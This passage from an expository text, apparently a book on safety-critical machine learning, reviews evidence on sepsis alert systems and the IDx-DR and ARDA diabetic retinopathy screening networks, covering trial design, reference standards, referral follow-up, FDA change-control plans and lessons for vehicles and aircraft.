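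Taj and colleagues conclude that such systems improve the process of care but the evidence on survival is much weaker. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions*, a review from October 2026, includes one randomised study with lower mortality and another with no material effect on sepsis outcomes. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (2026) reports that admissions to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4% after a hospital introduced a different model. However, it compares periods that began in 2011 and 2019, and many other things may have changed between them.

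The largest trial, SCREEN, tested a simple rule rather than a network. It covered 60,055 admissions in five Saudi hospitals, whose wards switched to visible alerts in random order. Critical Care Reviews summarises the results, published in 2025. The death rate was 3.2% with alerts and 3.1% without, but after adjustment for time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts. As in San Diego, the benefit depends heavily on the adjustment. Patients on wards with alerts also had more *Clostridioides difficile* infections, which antibiotics can cause, and more often began dialysis or similar kidney treatment. False alerts can therefore harm patients as well as waste nurses' time.

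### Adding clinical notes

In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce COMPOSER's false alarms. When the risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the doctors' and nurses' notes for symptoms. A conventional calculation then ranks sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it by likelihood. The system raises an alert if sepsis is in the top five and the notes indicate a suspected bacterial infection. When the score is above 0.75, the system raises an alert without consulting the notes.

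In tests on emergency visits from the last three months of 2023, the proportion of correct alerts rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity hardly changed. On 754 visits in May and June 2024, when the system ran live but silently, the proportion rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. Because nobody saw the alerts, the study could not measure their effect on patients' outcomes.

The improvement is probably smaller than these figures because the researchers counted correct and false alerts differently. For a patient with sepsis, they counted an alert as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions. For a patient without sepsis, they counted a false alert only if sepsis ranked first, although the system would also raise an alert if sepsis ranked second to fifth. With the notes, the system can also draw on clinicians' own suspicions again. If a doctor has already written that a bacterial infection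 is likely, an alert based on that note is more likely to be right but gives the doctor less new information.

### Monitoring a network that changes its own data

The San Diego team checks every two weeks whether COMPOSER's sensitivity and proportion of correct alerts have fallen, and a dashboard shows whether the typical input values are drifting. If performance falls below set limits, the team retrains the model under a plan agreed in advance. Retraining had not been necessary by the time of the 2024 study.

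Once staff act on the alerts, however, these measurements become harder to interpret. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help to produce the label that makes the alert count as correct. An alert may also lead to treatment early enough to prevent organ failure, in which case the patient never meets the definition of sepsis and a useful alert counts as false. A hospital could get a more reliable measurement by withholding the alerts for a random sample of patients, but if the alerts save lives, some of those patients would be worse off.

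## Screening for diabetic eye disease: a network authorised to decide without a doctor

IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, gives its result without a doctor checking the photographs, whereas the San Diego sepsis alerts go to a nurse, who decides what to do about them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency authorised in any field of medicine, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

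In diabetic retinopathy, high blood sugar damages the small blood vessels of the retina. The early stages usually cause no symptoms, and treatment works best before a patient notices anything wrong. Doctors therefore recommend regular eye examinations, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have them on schedule. Many of the others could be screened with a camera in a family doctor's office.

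### Why the task suits a network

IDx-DR handles one kind of image and answers one question, whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema). It works in four steps:

1. An operator photographs each retina twice, from set angles.
2. An algorithm checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view. If the pictures are inadequate, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and may try three more times.
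3. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, look for typical signs of the disease, such as bleeding and fatty deposits. The developers trained them on more than a million small pieces of retinal images.
4. Another trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single result.

Doctors described the signs of diabetic eye disease long before anyone built a network to find them, and they have an agreed scale for grading the disease. The developers therefore had a much better specification of what the network should detect than anyone has for detecting pedestrians.

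According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the doctor receives a message either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months. A specialist examines every patient who attends after a referral, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit but should not lead to treatment the patient doesn't need. Nobody checks a negative result until the next screening, so missed disease is the more serious error.

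IDx-DR is designed to detect only diabetic eye disease, so it can miss signs of other conditions. In the trial, it did not flag 6 of 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. A specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed the enlargement.

### The trial behind the authorisation

Between January and July 2017, ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The practices' own staff, none of whom had photographed an eye before, operated the system after four hours of training. Partway through, the practices began to seek out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar because the trial needed enough people with diabetic eye disease.

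The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial. To limit its influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began, held the images and results, and denied the company access to them until the data were final. The researchers had discussed the targets with the FDA in advance.

Of the 892 participants who completed every step, 40 had no complete reference grading, and IDx-DR could not grade the photographs of another 33. The main analysis covers the remaining 819.

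| Measure | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (diseased patients detected) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity (other patients cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Patients with gradable photographs | – | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

The measured sensitivity is above the 85% target, but the interval extends below it, so the trial does not establish that the true sensitivity exceeds 85%. The formal test was easier and required the trial to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which it did comfortably.

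IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease. According to the reference photographs, only one of the 25 had sight-threatening disease. The system detected all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, but a sample of 16 is only enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 17% of such patients.

A nearly identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images. With that sensitivity, it would have missed about six patients in the trial. The difference is a strong argument for prospective trials, in which researchers fix the system and the analysis before enrolling new patients in the setting where doctors will use it.

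### A reference standard better than the network's own view

To find out which patients had the disease, the researchers sent each one to a certified photographer, who widened the pupils and used a different camera. The pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina as IDx-DR's and showed depth. Three experienced readers at a specialised centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote, without seeing the network's results. Other readers examined cross-sectional scans for macular oedema.

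The scans showed oedema at the centre of the retina in 19 patients. The readers had identified only 6 of these patients from the photographs, even though the photographs were good. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19 for referral, possibly because of other damage in the same eyes.

The choice of reference standard can change a score considerably, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which standard was used. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, version 2.0 of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another.

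Specialists also miss disease that the reference standard detects. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease. IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87% looks reasonable by comparison, although those studies involved different patients and so do not prove that it is better than a specialist.

### Authorisation and liability

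The FDA placed IDx-DR in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes, and created a new category for it. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* defines the category as prescription software that evaluates images of the eye to screen for retinal disease. Later products in the category must meet the same special controls, which include a hazard analysis and software testing.

A family doctor usually cannot judge whether IDx-DR has read a retina correctly. The manufacturer therefore accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as innovative but exceptional. With Tesla's driver assistance, by contrast, the driver remains responsible. Accepting liability gives a manufacturer a financial reason to keep errors rare, although a patient may take years to discover that a negative result was wrong.

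### Photographs the software cannot grade

IDx-DR could grade almost everyone in the trial, but nearly a quarter of the patients needed eye drops first. Many clinics do not use drops, which sting, blur vision for hours and take time to work. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026), a review of six studies, found that the share of ungradable images varied widely among the four studies that reported it. The table lists those four.

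| System and country | Ungradable images | Eye drops |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, United States, young patients | 0% | No |
| EyeArt, United States | 29.4% | No |
| IDx-DR, United States, adults | 35.0% | No |
| Google's system, Thailand | 58.3% | Only after the first three months |

Google's system is called ARDA, short for automated retinal disease assessment. In an earlier study, Google researchers observed it in Thai clinics, where it rejected about a fifth of the images, partly because nurses often had to take them in rooms that were too bright. Patients whose images were rejected might have to travel to see a specialist, even if their eyes were healthy.

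Accepting poor images is worse than rejecting them. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested a Danish program that uses an older learning technique instead of a neural network. Human assessors considered 18.6% of the images ungradable, but the program accepted them all. It found disease in 14 of the 19 images from affected eyes, a sensitivity of 73.7%. Sensitivity was 80% when the poor images were excluded. The numbers are small, but the lack of a quality check probably caused some of the errors.

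### What 600,000 screenings in India showed

ARDA has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Roughly once a quarter, its developers randomly sampled about 400 images from all the sites using it, and three American ophthalmologists graded each one. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,537 of these images, one per patient, from 45 sites between 2019 and 2023.

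| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | All sight-threatening disease, including macular oedema |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 146 | 398 |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Diseased patients not referred | 0% | 3.7% |

ARDA graded four patients with severe or proliferative disease as moderate, which was too mild but still enough for a referral. The clinics also referred everyone whose images ARDA could not grade.

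Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease, assuming it missed none. With no misses among 146 patients, the 3/n rule shows only that the true miss rate is below about 2%, so the programme could have missed up to about 450 such people. For all sight-threatening disease, a miss rate of 3.7% would mean around 2,000 people missed across the whole programme, all with macular oedema.

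The true number of missed oedema cases may be higher. The ophthalmologists looked at the same photographs as ARDA, and the American scans had shown that photographs can fail to show most oedema. The study also left out images on which the three graders could not agree, which were probably the hardest. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that a prospective programme in Thailand found a somewhat lower sensitivity of 91.4% for vision-threatening disease among 7,651 patients.

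ARDA rejected 20.9% of the images in the Indian sample, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. Among patients over 60, ARDA rejected almost a third. If the sample is typical, the stricter standard sent about 47,000 more people to a specialist. Google chose this threshold to make the remaining results more accurate, but a hospital with few specialists might reasonably prefer a different one.

### Whether patients see a specialist

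A referral protects a patient's sight only if the patient sees the specialist. *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* (Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues, 2026) reports on patients in a Pennsylvania health system where doctors graded the photographs. Only 32.3% of the examinations that called for an eye care visit were followed by a recorded visit within six months. Even for proliferative retinopathy, only 35 of 82 were. Some patients may have had unrecorded visits to specialists outside the health system.

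Patients seem more likely to attend when they get their result immediately. Across their six studies, Leigh and colleagues found that patients were 1.9 times as likely to attend after AI screening (95% interval 1.2 to 3.0). They consider the evidence weak because several clinics also sent reminders or telephoned patients, and some compared patients who screened positive to people whom doctors had referred without screening.

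A randomised trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of speed. A network assessed all the patients, but one group heard the result at once and the other after three to five days. Attendance was 51.5% in the first group and 39.6% in the second. Suppose a network with IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87.2% served both groups. The share of diseased patients who reach a specialist would be

0.872 × 0.396 ≈ 35% with a delayed result

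0.872 × 0.515 ≈ 45% with an immediate result

A perfect network with delayed results would reach only 39.6%, so the faster answer is worth more than eliminating every missed case.

In March 2026, *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* also linked autonomous screening to more eye care visits in an exploratory comparison, not a randomised trial, of 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins Medicine. There is even less direct evidence that the networks prevent blindness. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most studies measure diagnostic accuracy rather than what happens to patients.

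### Changing a network after authorisation

The 2017 trial tested one fixed version of IDx-DR. As with Waymo's software updates, retraining the network would weaken the evidence from that trial. A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before significantly changing a device.

A predetermined change control plan avoids some of these applications. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry them out without asking again. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in 2022, according to RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

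- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make.
- **Modification protocol.** This explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the network, test it and release the update.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

The FDA issued an updated version of its guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a plan can include monitoring, conditions that trigger a response and a way to return to the previous version of the device. The guidance is not binding, but any change outside the accepted plan may need a new application.

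Some changes to the system call for a new trial. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another prospective study, which the company behind IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, ran at eight practices in 2023 when it adapted the system to a cheaper handheld camera. The new camera takes one picture per eye instead of two, and its pictures have less contrast and show less of the retina.

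Repeating a trial for every update would be expensive. To measure a sensitivity of about 87% to within two percentage points, a maker needs

1.96² × 0.87 × 0.13 / 0.02² ≈ 1,090

patients with the disease. If one patient in five has it, the trial has to enrol about 5,400 people, six times as many as in 2017. Testing an update on stored images is much cheaper, as long as the developers have not used the same images to choose between versions.

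The rules for monitoring are less extensive. Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. A missed case of retinopathy is unlikely to prompt a report, because the patient is reassured and may notice nothing for years. Outside change control plans, there appears to be no general requirement to keep measuring a released network's accuracy. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on monitoring after release, but only for generative AI (FDA, 2026), which does not include retinal classifiers like IDx-DR.

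Brant and colleagues believe theirs was the first large study of an authorised eye-screening AI in service, and they recommend that all makers publish such results. Their quarterly samples would still be slow to reveal a problem, because each has 400 images and only about 13 cases of severe or proliferative disease. If the sensitivity fell from 97% to 90%, the expected number of misses per quarter would rise from 0.4 to 1.3, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

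### What would carry over to a car or an aircraft

Car makers could use almost all of the trial's method. They could set their targets in advance, give the frozen software to an outside body and test it with ordinary users. This would prevent a team from relaxing a limit between the requirements and the test, as happened with the limit on repeated misses in the SMIRK braking system.

Part of the retinal trial's solution for ground truth would also carry over to aircraft detection. Developers can fly test encounters with aircraft that record their own positions, which gives them a reference independent of the camera. But they can do this only for encounters they arrange, whereas the retinal trial took patients as they came. Retinal photographs also have two advantages over driving video: each patient is a separate observation, and stored images remain a fair test of a new version of the network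 because its answers do not affect the images.

The required accuracy is a bigger obstacle. A trial with 198 diseased patients was large enough because regulators accepted a network that misses about one in eight. If they had allowed only one miss in 10,000, the limit for an on-demand function at SIL 4, the trial would have needed about 30,000 diseased patients with no misses, 150 times as many as it had. Regulators could accept the higher miss rate because the disease progresses slowly, a missed patient may be detected the following year, and many patients would otherwise have had no examination.

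The same reasoning applies to automatic emergency braking, as long as it supplements an attentive driver and rarely brakes without cause. Preventing half of the collisions that drivers fail to avoid would be a real gain. The reasoning no longer applies once the network replaces the driver, because the network's misses then take the place of the driver's.

Screening also allows more time to get a usable image than driving does. IDx-DR's operator can make six attempts at a usable photograph and wait half an hour for the eye drops to work. A car at 70 km/h travels 19 metres every second, and its next image usually shows the same difficult scene.

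IDx-DR also has a safe default when it cannot give a reliable answer, which is to refer the patient to a specialist. Referral does little harm and is always available, provided that there are enough specialists and the patient attends. Designers of other systems have to check whether they have such a default before they rely on a network that can abstain. A train can usually stop, and a driverless taxi can often pull over, although stopping in a live motorway lane is dangerous. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and SMIRK leaves the brakes off when it rejects a detection.

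Even a good default protects only against uncertainty that the system detects. All 25 patients whom IDx-DR missed had photographs that passed its quality check, so the system cleared them instead of referring them. Another screening a year later could still find their disease, but a driverless car that fails to detect a pedestrian has no comparable opportunity to correct the error.
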